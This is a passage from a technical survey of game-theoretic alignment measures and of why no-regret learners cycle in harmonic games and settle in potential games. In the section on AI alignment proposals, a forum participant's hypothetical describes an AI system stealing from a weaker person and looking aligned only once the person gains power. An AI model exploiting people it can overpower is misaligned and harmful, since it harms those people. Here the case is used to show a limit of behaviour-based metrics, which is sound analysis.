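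Across Prisoner's Dilemmas from earlier experiments, Demuynck and colleagues find that the index has a correlation of 0.64 with the risk of cooperating with a defector, but almost no correlation (−0.01) with the temptation to defect on a cooperator.

Success with people does not carry over to selfish learning algorithms. The button game has an index of 1, but a learner that pursues only its own payoff will soon press the button and keep pressing it. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) uses the common-interest and zero-sum parts to study when learning becomes chaotic, but first removes terms that depend on only one player's action. In a three-action example, the common-interest part looks substantial before this step but is only a quarter of the zero-sum part afterward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same step removes the own and outside effects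 and leaves only the interaction, which is identical for both players, so it discards everything that gave the dilemma its score of 0.85.

### Proposals from AI alignment research

Researchers in AI alignment came to this problem by asking when agents must compete for attainable utility, which is how much an agent could achieve across a range of possible goals. They had results for constant-sum games and partial results for common-payoff games, so they looked for a measure of alignment that would also cover the games in between. The measure had to put these two classes at opposite extremes and respond sensibly when someone rescales payoffs or adds a constant to them.

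A useful distinction from this work is between global metrics, which depend only on the game, and local metrics, which also depend on how the players behave. All the measures discussed so far are global. Another global proposal defines misalignment as

(max u₁ + max u₂) − max(u₁ + u₂).

Misalignment is the total payoff the players must give up because they cannot all have their favourite outcome at once. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of the two players could get 5, but the best total is 6, so misalignment is 10 − 6 = 4. In matching pennies it is 2.

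It is also 2 in the version of matching pennies with favours of 10. That value is sensible for a measure of incompatible wishes, since the players want the same favours from each other and disagree only about the original bet. Its weakness is that it uses only the best outcomes, so it is 0 for any game with one outcome that everybody likes best, however bad the others are.

A local metric came out of *open problem how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The accepted answer holds Row's strategy fixed and asks how well Column treats Row, compared with the best and worst that Column could do:

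alignment of Column with Row = (Row's payoff − worst) / (best − worst).

At mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Column's alignment with Row is 0, because Row gets a payoff of 1 when Column could have given it 5 by cooperating. If both cooperate, Column's alignment is 1. Column can even be perfectly aligned with Row in a zero-sum game by deliberately losing. The formula uses only Row's payoffs, so the two players' payoffs don't need a common unit, and Column can be aligned with Row without Row being aligned with Column.

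The formula fails at the equilibrium of matching pennies. When Row tosses a fair coin, nothing Column does affects Row's average payoff, so Row's best and worst average payoffs are equal. One suggestion in the discussion is to define alignment as 1 in such cases, but this would count players in a game of pure conflict as perfectly aligned. Another is to let Column choose after seeing Row's strategy.

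A participant in the discussion raises a problem with judging alignment by behaviour. In their example, an AI system steals from a person who cannot safely steal back. If the person becomes equally powerful, the game turns into a Prisoner's Dilemma, and some theories of rational choice would lead both sides to cooperate. The AI system would then look aligned, although only the person's power has changed. A local metric describes how a player acts in the present situation, and the player may act differently in another.

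Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study people who each have an AI agent acting for them. They distinguish whether an agent wants what its user wants from whether the agents' aims are compatible with one another. For the first, they centre the two payoff functions, scale them to the same size and measure the distance between them:

individual alignment = 1 − ½ × distance.

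Their second measure, collective alignment, is based on how far each agent's payoffs are from the group's average payoffs, and gives more weight to agents with more at stake. For two agents with equal stakes and the usual Euclidean distance, it equals 1 − √index, so it is only 0.08 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the motorway, each loses 3 to congestion, and if both choose the beach road, each loses 2. Each car would ideally have the motorway to itself and get 6. The best average they can achieve is 4, with one car on each road. But each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. The drop from 6 to 4 comes from incompatible wishes, and the drop from 4 to 3 comes from failing to cooperate.

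Sourbut and colleagues prove that collective alignment limits the first kind of loss, but that perfect individual alignment is not enough to prevent the second. Even if every agent wants exactly what its user wants and never makes a mistake, the welfare lost at the only equilibrium can be almost as large as the gap between the best and worst conceivable welfare.

Units are a problem here too, because individual alignment doesn't depend on how strongly an agent's payoffs express its user's preferences. If one agent exaggerates and the other does not, agents that cooperate perfectly will still reach an outcome where no other outcome would be better for everyone, but it may not have the highest total for the users.

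### Loss at equilibrium

The price of anarchy measures how much the players lose by acting separately. It is usually the best possible total payoff divided by the total at the worst equilibrium, which is 6/2 = 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This ratio changes if we add a constant to every payoff, even though the players' incentives stay the same. Adding 100, for example, reduces it to 206/202, or about 1.02. The difference between the two totals stays at 4, so it is a safer basis for comparison.

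Using the worst equilibrium also counts failures to coordinate. In the battle of the sexes, both pure equilibria achieve the best total of 5, but in the mixed equilibrium the players often fail to coordinate and get only 2.4 in total, so the loss is 2.6. Even a common-interest game can have a loss if the players can get stuck in a bad equilibrium.

Conversely, a zero-sum game never has a loss, because the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Matching pennies and the button game both score 0, however much is at stake. The measure captures avoidable damage to the group but not what one player takes from another.

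Sourbut and colleagues prove that a game arbitrarily close to common interest can still have a very bad outcome as its only equilibrium. The traveller's dilemma is an example. Two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the higher one also pays 2 to the other. The index is about 0.007, and the harmonic share is also below 0.01. But each player gains by naming one less than the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to name 2, which gives them 4 in total instead of a possible 200.

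For many real problems, nobody can write down the payoffs needed for such a calculation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) instead grades coordination failures by judgement on five conditions, including the harm actors do to others and the difficulty of enforcing an agreement. Each grade is a power of ten, from 10 to 10,000, and the "Tragedy Index" is their geometric mean. Governing transformative AI scores 3,981, while climate change, bank runs and nuclear rivalry each score 1,000. This fourfold gap depends heavily on the choice of scale. If each grade were worth twice the one below it instead of ten times, the same judgements would give a gap of about 1.5-fold.

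### The measures side by side

The next table shows the measures for the same six games. "Incompatible wishes" is the sum of the players' highest payoffs minus the highest total payoff, and "loss at equilibrium" is the highest total payoff minus the total payoff at the worst equilibrium.

| Game | Harmonic share | Index | Incompatible wishes | Loss at equilibrium | Coco value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
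| Matching pennies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Matching pennies with favours of 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 20 | 11, 9 |
| Battle of the sexes (payoffs 3 and 2) | 0 | 0.07 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 0.85 | 4 | 4 | 3, 3 |
| Button game | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Junction game | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, −1 |

The junction game has an index of 1 because exactly one vehicle always waits, so the total never changes.

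No single measure could replace the others. The index and incompatible wishes are useful for judging whether players will fight over an outcome, while the loss at equilibrium is useful for deciding whether to step in. The measures also need different information, as the final table shows.

| Measure | Needs comparable payoffs? | Works for more than two players? | Predicts learning? | Registers harm? |
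|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic share | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Coco value | Yes, and side payments | Only in an extended form | No, it assumes an agreement | Only as a bargaining threat |
| Index of Demuynck and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, but greater harm can lower it |
| Payoff correlation | No | Yes, averaged over pairs | No, but it tracks human cooperation | Yes, but not its size |
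| Incompatible wishes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Alignment at a given outcome | No | Yes, one pair at a time | No, it takes behaviour as given | Yes, as a fraction of the harm possible |
| Collective alignment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with the same problem as the index |
| Loss at equilibrium | Yes | Yes | No, it assumes equilibrium | Only if the total falls |

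## Why learners circle in harmonic games

The best evidence for placing harmonic games opposite potential games comes from learning. When players adjust their strategies continuously by one of the standard no-regret rules and observe their payoffs exactly, play settles in potential games but keeps returning close to where it started in harmonic games. This contrast depends on both continuous adjustment and exact observation. In harmonic games, learners who move in steps drift outward, learners who look ahead settle, and noise pushes play towards the edges of the strategy space.

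### Exponential weights and its relatives

Under exponential weights, also called multiplicative weights, a player scores each action by the total payoff it would have earned so far against the others' play. The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(η × score), where η is the step size. So after each round, the player multiplies each action's probability by e^(η × payoff), using that round's payoff, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two equally likely actions have payoffs of 1 and −1 in every round and η is 0.1, the probability of the better one rises from 50% to 55% after one round and to 88% after ten.

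As the steps shrink towards zero, the rule becomes the replicator dynamics, a standard model in evolutionary biology:

rate of change of an action's probability = probability × (the action's payoff − the player's average payoff).

If a player starts from an even mix and follows this rule, its total regret never exceeds the natural logarithm of its number of actions, whatever the other players do. For two actions, the limit is about 0.69. Because the limit does not grow over time, the player's average regret goes to zero.

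Exponential weights belongs to a family of learning rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. At each moment, the player picks the mixed strategy that maximises its total payoff so far minus a penalty, the regulariser, which is usually smallest for an even mix. Without the penalty, the player would jump to whichever action had done best. A penalty of Σ p log p, summed over the action probabilities p, gives exponential weights, while one based on Σ p² gives a rule that moves the probabilities in proportion to payoff differences.

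### An orbit in matching pennies

Let x and y now be the probabilities that Row and Column show heads. Row earns 2y − 1 on average from heads and 1 − 2y from tails, and Column's payoffs are the reverse. The replicator dynamics are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 2)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x).

Row shifts towards heads when Column shows heads more than half the time, and Column shifts towards tails when Row does.

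The rate of change of log x(1 − x) is (1 − 2x)/(x(1 − x)) times dx/dt, which equals (1 − 2x)(4y − 2). By the same calculation, log y(1 − y) changes at the rate (1 − 2y)(2 − 4x). The first rate is −2(1 − 2x)(1 − 2y) and the second is the same expression with a plus sign, so they cancel. The sum

log x(1 − x) + log y(1 − y)

therefore never changes. A quantity with this property is a constant of motion.

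The sum is highest at the equilibrium, where x = y = ½, and falls without limit as x or y approaches 0 or 1. Play must therefore follow a closed loop around the equilibrium. Suppose Row starts at 0.8 and Column at 0.5. Column moves towards tails, Row follows, and play passes through (0.5, 0.2), (0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8) before it returns to (0.8, 0.5). The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is 0.04 at each of these points.

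Averaged over a full loop, the strategies equal their equilibrium values. Row's log-odds, log(x/(1 − x)), change at the rate 4y − 2 and return to their starting value after each loop, so y must average ½. The same argument applies to x. Both players also earn 0 on average, as they would in equilibrium. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) point out in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that many people had taken such averages as evidence that learners find the equilibrium, although the strategies themselves never approach it.

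Now suppose Column wants to match as well. Column's equation changes sign, and the players share the average payoff φ = (2x − 1)(2y − 1), which changes at the rate

dφ/dt = 4x(1 − x)(2y − 1)² + 4y(1 − y)(2x − 1)².

This is never negative and is zero only where play has stopped. From the same starting point, Column now moves towards heads, Row follows, and φ rises from 0 towards 1 as both approach playing heads with certainty. Play cannot circle, because φ would have to fall for play to return to an earlier point.

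### From matching pennies to every harmonic game

Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family is recurrent in two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, where every action has positive probability. Recurrence means that, from almost every start, play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. If a zero-sum game has no fully mixed equilibrium, the probabilities of some actions fall to zero and play keeps moving among the rest. Play settles only if the game's only equilibrium is pure, as in the button game.

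The question remained open for harmonic games in general until Legacci and colleagues, in the paper on the geometric decomposition, looked for a version of the split that applies to motion. Helmholtz's theorem divides a flow in ordinary space into a gradient part and an incompressible part, which has no divergence. An incompressible flow may stretch and bend a set of starting points, but it preserves the set's volume, so the points cannot all converge to one resting point. They hoped that potential games would produce the gradient flows and harmonic games the incompressible ones.

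With ordinary Euclidean distance, the replicator dynamics of a potential game may not be a gradient, even with one player. Suppose the player chooses between A, which pays 0, and B, which pays 1, with probabilities x_A and x_B. The average payoff is x_B, and this is a potential. Under the replicator dynamics, x_A changes at the rate −x_A·x_B and x_B at the rate x_B − x_B². If these rates formed a gradient, the derivative of the first with respect to x_B would equal the derivative of the second with respect to x_A. The derivatives are −x_A and 0, so under Helmholtz's theorem the dynamics of this potential game would not be a pure gradient.

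Legacci and colleagues replace Euclidean distance with the Shahshahani metric, in which the squared length of a small step is the sum of (change in probability)²/probability over the actions. For a player with two actions, the same small shift in probability is about five times as long when one action has a probability of 1% as when both have 50%. Under this metric, the replicator dynamics move each player in the direction that raises its own payoff most steeply. In a potential game, the players' joint motion therefore follows the steepest ascent of the potential.

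They then prove that a game is incompressible under this metric exactly when it is harmonic, and that the resulting split is the one Candogan and colleagues had found by counting gains on a graph. They also prove that every such game has a constant of motion. They find both results surprising, because volumes, graphs and conserved quantities have no obvious connection. For the replicator dynamics, we can trace all three to one sum:

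S = the sum, over all players and all their actions, of (the action's payoff − the player's average payoff).

The logarithm of each probability changes at the rate given by the bracket, so the logarithm of the product of all the probabilities changes at the sum of these rates, S. The Shahshahani divergence is S/2. When all players choose pure actions, S is the total gain from every one-player deviation. A game is harmonic exactly when this total is zero at every pure profile. Since S is linear in each player's mixed strategy, it is then zero for all mixed strategies too. The volume and the product of the probabilities are therefore conserved in the same games, the harmonic ones.

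If we drop one redundant probability per player, the ordinary Euclidean divergence is S, so it vanishes for the same games. Euclidean distance fails for potential games, where we need the Shahshahani metric to represent them as gradients.

Recurrence follows from the two conserved quantities. Because the product of probabilities stays constant, play that starts away from the edges remains away from them. The dynamics carry a small patch of starting points to one image after one unit of time, another after two, and so on. These images all have the same volume and lie in a region of finite volume, so two of them must overlap. Following the overlap backwards in time shows that some points of the original patch return to it. Poincaré's recurrence theorem shows that almost every point in the patch returns to it infinitely often.

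Legacci and colleagues show that orbits in harmonic games are exact loops when there are two players with two actions each, two players with two and three actions respectively, or three players with two actions each. In larger games, play may return close to an earlier point without ever retracing its path.

In the paper on no-regret learning, Legacci and colleagues extend recurrence to the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family and to games that are harmonic for some choice of Abdou and colleagues' weights on actions. The Shahshahani metric suits only the replicator dynamics, so they work in the space of scores. Follow-the-regularised-leader preserves volume there in every game, so volume alone cannot distinguish harmonic games from potential games. The proof of recurrence also needs a constant of motion, which harmonic games have. For the exponential weights algorithm, this constant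 is the product of all the probabilities, each raised to the power of its action's weight.

The harmonic share uses equal weights, so it can fall even though play still circles. If we multiply Row's payoffs in matching pennies by ten, the product x(1 − x)[y(1 − y)]¹⁰ stays constant and play still follows a closed loop. If we instead list tails a hundred times among Row's strategies, the exponential weights algorithm multiplies the probability of every copy by the same factor, so the total probability of tails changes exactly as before. Both changes lower the harmonic share, the second almost to 0. A harmonic share near 0 therefore does not guarantee that learners will settle, unless the weights are chosen to remove such effects.

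### Finite steps spiral outward

Actual algorithms move in steps, and a step along the tangent of a circle ends outside it. Legacci and colleagues illustrate this with the squared penalty in matching pennies. Away from the edges, each round moves x by η(4y − 2) and y by η(2 − 4x). This step is perpendicular to the line from the equilibrium to the current point and 4η times as long. By Pythagoras' theorem, each round multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 16η².

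With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 16% per round. If Row starts at 0.6 and Column at 0.5, then after 22 rounds play is farther from the equilibrium than the nearest edge is. With η = 0.01, this takes about 2,000 rounds. Once play reaches the edges, it ends up cycling endlessly through best responses.

Exponential weights has the same problem. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) studies two-player constant-sum games and networks of them that have a fully mixed equilibrium. The product of probabilities, weighted to suit the equilibrium and the step sizes, now shrinks in every round unless play is already at an equilibrium. Play therefore approaches the edges, however small the constant step is. A smaller step makes each error smaller, but the errors all push outward and accumulate. In *Multiplicative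 Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) independently found the same movement away from equilibrium, including with decreasing step sizes and with other regularisers.

The path is also hard to predict. Cheung and Piliouras (2020) show in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* that exponential weights with small constant steps is chaotic in zero-sum games, except trivial ones in which each player has a clear best action. Two runs with almost the same initial scores soon diverge. In rock-paper-scissors, some starting points arbitrarily close to the even mix lead to a moment when each player puts almost all its probability on one action. Play leaves such extremes but returns to them infinitely often, even though the game has no pure equilibrium.

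### Looking one step ahead

The plain rule goes wrong because each player responds to the other's current strategy, which changes during the same step. Ideally, each player would use the payoffs at the end of the step. Players can't do this directly because those payoffs depend on everyone's next move, but two practical methods approximate it.

In the extra-step method, players take a trial step, observe the payoffs there, return to where they started, and use those payoffs for the real step. Optimistic learning avoids the second observation by assuming that payoffs will change in the next round as they did in the last, so it uses twice the current payoffs minus the previous ones. Legacci and colleagues treat both as forms of extrapolation.

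In matching pennies with the squared penalty, we can calculate how each rule changes the squared distance from equilibrium, as long as play stays away from the edges.

| Rule | Payoffs used for a step | Factor per step | Factor for η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | At the start of the step | 1 + 16η² | 1.16 |
| Ideal | At the end of the step | 1/(1 + 16η²) | 0.86 |
| Extra-step | At a trial point | 1 − 16η² + 256η⁴ | 0.87 |
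| Optimistic | Twice the current minus the previous | (1 + √(1 − 64η²))/2 in the long run | 0.80 |

The plain rule moves away from the equilibrium about as fast as the other rules approach it. In continuous time, the factor would be exactly 1.

Legacci and colleagues prove that both forms of extrapolation bring play to the set of Nash equilibria in every harmonic game, if the steps are small enough. Each player's total regret also stays bounded however long play continues. The steps must be smaller when there are more players or when payoffs respond more sharply to changes in strategy. Earlier proofs for two-player zero-sum games relied on a convex structure that harmonic games with more players lack, since even their sets of equilibria can be non-convex.

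That theorem gives no speed of convergence, but *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) does. After t rounds, the distance to an equilibrium is at most a constant times e^(−γη²t), so this bound shrinks by a fixed percentage each round. The distance here is a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance derived from the regulariser. The paper also shows that, among the equilibria that satisfy the harmonic balance condition, play reaches the one closest to the starting point in a weighted version of this distance.

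The result requires a regulariser that becomes infinitely steep at the edges, which holds for exponential weights but not for the squared penalty. The game must also be regular near the equilibria that play can reach, which roughly means that incentives grow in proportion to the distance from equilibrium. Pairwise games always meet this second condition, and Lazarsfeld and colleagues give examples of other games that do too.

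The practical speed is less certain because γ depends on the game and the starting point and could be tiny. The step size can also be at most 1/880, and less if payoffs are large or change quickly. Even if γ were 1, the largest permitted step would guarantee a reduction by a factor of e (about 2.7) only about every 770,000 rounds. Learning may be much faster in practice, as in the table above, where steps of 0.1 work well.

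Lazarsfeld and colleagues also prove that, in pairwise harmonic games, plain learning moves away from every fully mixed equilibrium at a geometric rate while play stays within a given distance of it. Their proof tracks an energy function based on the regulariser. The energy is constant in continuous time, grows under the plain rule, and shrinks under the ideal rule. Optimistic and extra-step learning stay close enough to the ideal rule that the energy shrinks under them too.

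### Noisy payoffs

These convergence results assume that each player knows the exact average payoff of each of its actions against the others' current mixed strategies. Real learners usually see only a noisy sample of these payoffs. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* returns to plain learning in continuous time and adds random shocks to the payoffs that players observe.

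In matching pennies, suppose a shock moves Row's log-odds from 0 to either 1 or −1 with equal probability. In both cases x(1 − x) falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. Shocks that favour neither side therefore push play outward on average, and a harmonic game's dynamics have no pull towards the centre to counteract them.

The paper proves that in any game, with any amount of noise that affects all payoffs, each player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time. Play can converge only to a pure equilibrium, and harmonic games generically have none, so noisy learners in them do not converge. On average, they leave any region away from the edges of the strategy space in finite time but take infinitely long to return, although individual runs may return in finite time. They also do not settle on any smaller set of actions. They keep alternating at random between nearly pure strategies,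 so a smooth orbit describes their behaviour poorly.

Looking ahead does not reliably make learning converge when players observe payoffs with noise. In their paper on the geometric decomposition, Legacci and colleagues cite earlier work on two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, where optimistic learning converges if players observe payoffs perfectly but diverges if they do not. Their paper on no-regret learning leaves open how extrapolation performs in harmonic games when players see only the payoffs of the actions they play.

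### Circling depends on the learner too

Looking ahead has the opposite effect in some potential games. Cheung and Piliouras measure how the volume of a set of starting scores changes as the players learn. With exponential weights, the volume grows exponentially in zero-sum games and shrinks in coordination games, where both players receive the same payoff. With the optimistic version, which looks ahead, the volume shrinks in zero-sum games and grows in coordination games. They warn that volume is an imperfect guide to stability, because scores can spread out while the strategies remain close together near a pure profile. But their result rules out the claim that optimism makes learning more stable in every game.

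Learners can cycle even in a game with no harmonic part. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studies two players who each choose one of two identical resources, such as roads. Each player's cost is half the number of players on their chosen road. This is a potential game, and each player wants to avoid the other. Suppose both use a very large step, multiplying the probability of each road by e^(−10 × cost). If they start with the same uneven mix, both shift away from the busier road, overcrowd the other one, and then shift back. Almost all such starts lead to a cycle in which both players alternate between choosing the first road about 86% and 14% of the time. If the roads have different costs, the same rule can produce chaos.

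A slightly different version of the rule multiplies each probability by 1 − ε × cost instead of (1 − ε)^cost, where ε is the learning rate. The two are nearly the same for small ε. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that the linear version always lowers the expected potential, which here is a cost, and converges in every congestion game, even at the learning rate that makes the exponential version cycle.

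Whether learners circle therefore depends on both the game and the learning rule. The harmonic part explains circling when learning is plain, continuous and free of noise, but only if the rest of the game does not override it. In the priority games of Lin and colleagues, for example, the harmonic part changes the size of gains but never makes a move against the potential profitable. Two learners may also cycle because their steps are too large, so cycling alone does not show that their game is harmonic.

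## When games with both parts cycle and when they settle

In a potential game, learners can climb the potential, while in a purely harmonic game, plain learning in continuous time keeps returning close to where it started. Most games have both parts. For two-by-two games, we can check exactly when the harmonic share determines which behaviour to expect. It does so near either end of its range but not in the middle. In larger games, even a share close to 0 doesn't rule out a cycle.

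### Exact limits for two-by-two games

When Row switches from −1 to +1, it gains 2a₁ + 2k₁y, where a₁ is its own effect, k₁ is its interaction and y is Column's action. Column gains 2a₂ + 2k₂x from the same switch, where x is Row's action. A two-by-two game has an improvement cycle exactly when each player's interaction is larger in size than its own effect and the two interactions have opposite signs. The first condition is needed because a cycle passes through all four profiles, so each player must want to move one way when the other plays +1 and the opposite way when the other plays −1. The second is needed because one player must want to match and the other to mismatch. If both wanted to match, their moves would lead to a matching profile and stop there.

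We can now compare them with the harmonic share:

harmonic share = (k₁ − k₂)² / (2(a₁² + a₂² + k₁² + k₂²)).

In a game with a cycle, k₁ and k₂ have opposite signs, so the numerator is larger than k₁² + k₂². The own effects are smaller than the interactions, so the denominator is smaller than 4(k₁² + k₂²). The share is therefore above ¼.

In a game without a cycle, the interactions may have the same sign, or one may be zero. The numerator is then at most k₁² + k₂² and the share at most ½. If the signs are opposite, some player's own effect must be at least as large as its interaction. Suppose that player is Row. The share is then at most

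(|k₁| + |k₂|)² / (2(2k₁² + k₂²)),

which is largest when |k₂| is twice |k₁|, where it equals ¾. A share above ¾ therefore guarantees a cycle.

The last column of the next table shows how often each range occurs if all payoffs are independent draws from the same normal distribution.

| Harmonic share | Potentialness | Improvement cycle? | Proportion of random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most ¼ | At least 0.63 | Never | 61% |
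| Between ¼ and ¾ | Between 0.37 and 0.63 | Sometimes | 33% |
| Above ¾ | Below 0.37 | Always | 6% |

One random game in eight has a cycle. In the middle range, the proportion is about one in five.

As an example from the middle range, suppose Row plays matching pennies for a stake of 8, Column plays for a stake of 1, and someone also pays one of them 8 for showing heads.

| Who receives the payment | Row's gain from switching to heads | Column's gain from switching to heads | Harmonic share | Cycle? |
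|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 24 if Column shows heads, −8 if tails | −2 if Row shows heads, 2 if tails | 0.5 | Yes |
| Column | 16 if Column shows heads, −16 if tails | 6 if Row shows heads, 10 if tails | 0.5 | No |

The potential and harmonic energies are both 324, whether the payment goes to Row or to Column. If Row is paid, play still cycles because the payment is too small to outweigh Row's stake. The payment does outweigh Column's stake, so if Column is paid, Column always shows heads, Row matches, and play settles there.

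A tiny change in payoffs can have the same effect. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) compares two games that differ only in one player's payoff at one outcome, which is slightly positive in the first game and slightly negative in the second. If these payoffs are 0.01 and −0.01, the harmonic shares are 0.663 and 0.670. Players who keep making improving moves reach an equilibrium in the first game but cycle forever in the second.

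Plain continuous learning also circles in a two-by-two game with a cycle. Rescaling one player's payoffs makes the two players' interactions exact opposites, so the game becomes strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium. Learners can therefore circle even when the potential energy is almost three times the harmonic energy.

### Experiments with random games

*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* looks for similar limits by experiment, using a million random games of each size. Its learning algorithm is a form of exponential weights called online mirror descent. The step size starts at 8 and shrinks to about 5.5 by round 2,000, which is large for payoffs between 0 and 1. If one action earns 0.5 more than another in the first round, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows about 55-fold.

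All players start from an even mix of their actions. A run counts as converged if, within 2,000 rounds, every player's payoff is within one part in 100 million of what its best response would earn. The experiment groups the games into 20 equal bands of potentialness and records how often runs converge in each band.

Runs rarely converge when potentialness is below 0.4 and mostly converge when it is above 0.6. These values correspond to harmonic shares of about 0.69 and 0.31, close to the exact limits for two-by-two games. The trend is the same with 25 random starting points per game, and also with smaller steps. However, games with two actions per player and similar potentialness differ widely in how often they converge.

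The experiment tests convergence only in games that have a strict pure equilibrium, where each player would lose by deviating. The paper gives a good reason for this, since earlier work proved that only such equilibria are stable under this family of algorithms. But because of this restriction, the convergence rates do not apply to all games with a given potentialness. In two-by-two games, a strict pure equilibrium also rules out an improvement cycle, so any failure to converge there must have another cause, such as the large steps.

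Games with higher potentialness are also more likely to have a strict pure equilibrium, both when comparing games of different sizes and when comparing games of the same size. As games grow, the probability that a random game has a pure equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. However, potentialness varies little among large random games. With four players and seven actions each, nearly all have a potentialness within 0.01 of 0.39, whether or not they have a pure equilibrium.

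The paper also reports potentialness values between 0 and 0.5 for the Jordan game, a family of two-by-two games with only a mixed equilibrium. The formula predicts this range for games with a cycle and interactions of equal size. If the sizes differ, potentialness can reach almost 0.63 while the game still has a cycle.

### Auctions and contests

Economic games have more structure than random ones. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid, even if it loses. If the bidders know each other's values, this auction has no pure equilibrium. It also has the lowest potentialness of the auctions and contests in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, and the learning algorithm does not converge in it. The algorithm converges in first-price auctions, second-price auctions and Tullock contests (where the chance of winning is proportional to spending), all of which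 have much higher potentialness.

The paper then varies the balance between the two parts of each game by multiplying the potential part by α and the harmonic part by 1 − α. It runs the algorithm from 100 random starting points for each mixture. In every game, learning starts to converge at the mixture where a strict pure equilibrium appears. The potentialness at that point is highest for the all-pay auction and lower for games whose original potentialness was higher.

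The thresholds differ because an equilibrium depends on only a few of the numbers that go into potentialness. A profile is a strict equilibrium if every move away from it loses more in the potential part than it gains in the harmonic part, whereas potentialness adds up the squared gains over the whole game. In the version of matching pennies with stakes of 8 and 1, payments to either player leave the harmonic part unchanged. A payment to Row for showing heads ends the cycle when it reaches 16, at a potentialness of 0.60, while a payment to Column ends it when it reaches 2, at a potentialness of only 0.44.

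In another example, the symmetric first-price auction has one strict pure equilibrium with 21 evenly spaced bids. With 20, it also has a pure equilibrium that is not strict, although potentialness is nearly the same.

Private information makes learning easier in these games. In another experiment, each of two bidders knows its own value but only the probabilities of the other's. Potentialness rises with the number of possible values in all the auctions and contests tested. With two or four possible values, the all-pay auction gains a pure equilibrium, and the algorithm converges to it. Each bidder now has more strategies, because a strategy must assign a bid to every possible value. More strategies would lower the potentialness of a random game, so the game's size does not explain the rise. The experiment is small, though, with at most four values and four bids.

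### Three actions remove the lower limit

A harmonic share of at most ¼ rules out a cycle only in two-by-two games. The Shapley game is a standard example of a game where learning fails. Several payoff tables go by that name, and this one comes from *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022).

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: 1** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
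| **Row: 2** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Row: 3** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each player wants to choose a different action from the other, but they disagree about who should get the payoff of 2. If Row plays action 1 and Column plays action 2, Column gains 1 by switching to action 3. Row then gains 1 by switching to action 2, Column gains 1 by switching to action 1, and so on through all six profiles in which their actions differ. The harmonic share is exactly ¼ and the potentialness is 0.63.

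We can make the share as small as we like without removing the cycle. Replace the payoffs of 2 and 1 with 1.5 + z and 1.5 − z. The harmonic share becomes

4z² / (4z² + 3),

and each move in the cycle gains 2z. If z is 0.05, the harmonic share is 0.003 and the potentialness is 0.95. This is higher than the 0.94 reported for the battle of the sexes, in which learning converges. Yet the game has no pure equilibrium for any z above zero. Its potential is equally high at all six profiles with different actions, so even a very small harmonic part decides which way the players move between them. Such ties are rare in random games, but they arise naturally when the rules treat several outcomes alike.

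A weaker version of the two-by-two result holds for larger games. For each size of game, a harmonic share close enough to 1 guarantees a cycle, but how close depends on the size, and there may also be a pure equilibrium outside the cycle. In a harmonic game, the gains into and out of each profile balance, so after an improving move there must be another one available. If we keep following such moves, some profile must eventually repeat. A sufficiently small potential part cannot reverse any of the moves in this cycle, so the cycle remains.

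### What closeness to a potential game guarantees

In the modified Shapley game with z = 0.05, players cycle forever but never gain more than 0.1 from a move in the cycle. Candogan and colleagues prove a general limit on such gains. Let δ be the largest difference, over all one-player moves, between the moving player's gain in the real game and its gain in a chosen potential game. The gains in the potential game add up to zero around any closed sequence of moves, so the real gains add up to at most δ times the number of moves. If every move is an improvement, no single gain can exceed this total.

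A cycle that visits each profile at most once has at most h moves, where h is the number of profiles. So if players revise one at a time in random order and move only when they gain, play ends up among profiles where no player can gain more than δh by deviating.

This guarantee is often too weak to be useful. With four players and seven actions each, h is 2,401. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, nobody can gain more than 1, so the guarantee adds information only if δ is below about 0.0004. It also can't distinguish games that settle from games that cycle. δ is 2 and the limit on gains is 8 both in matching pennies, where improving moves never settle, and in one of Candogan and colleagues' two-by-two examples, where they always lead to the only equilibrium.

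δ is measured in payoff units and the harmonic share is not, so a small share sets no fixed limit on how much players can gain by deviating. A small harmonic energy does limit that gain, because δ for the least-squares potential is at most the square root of the energy.

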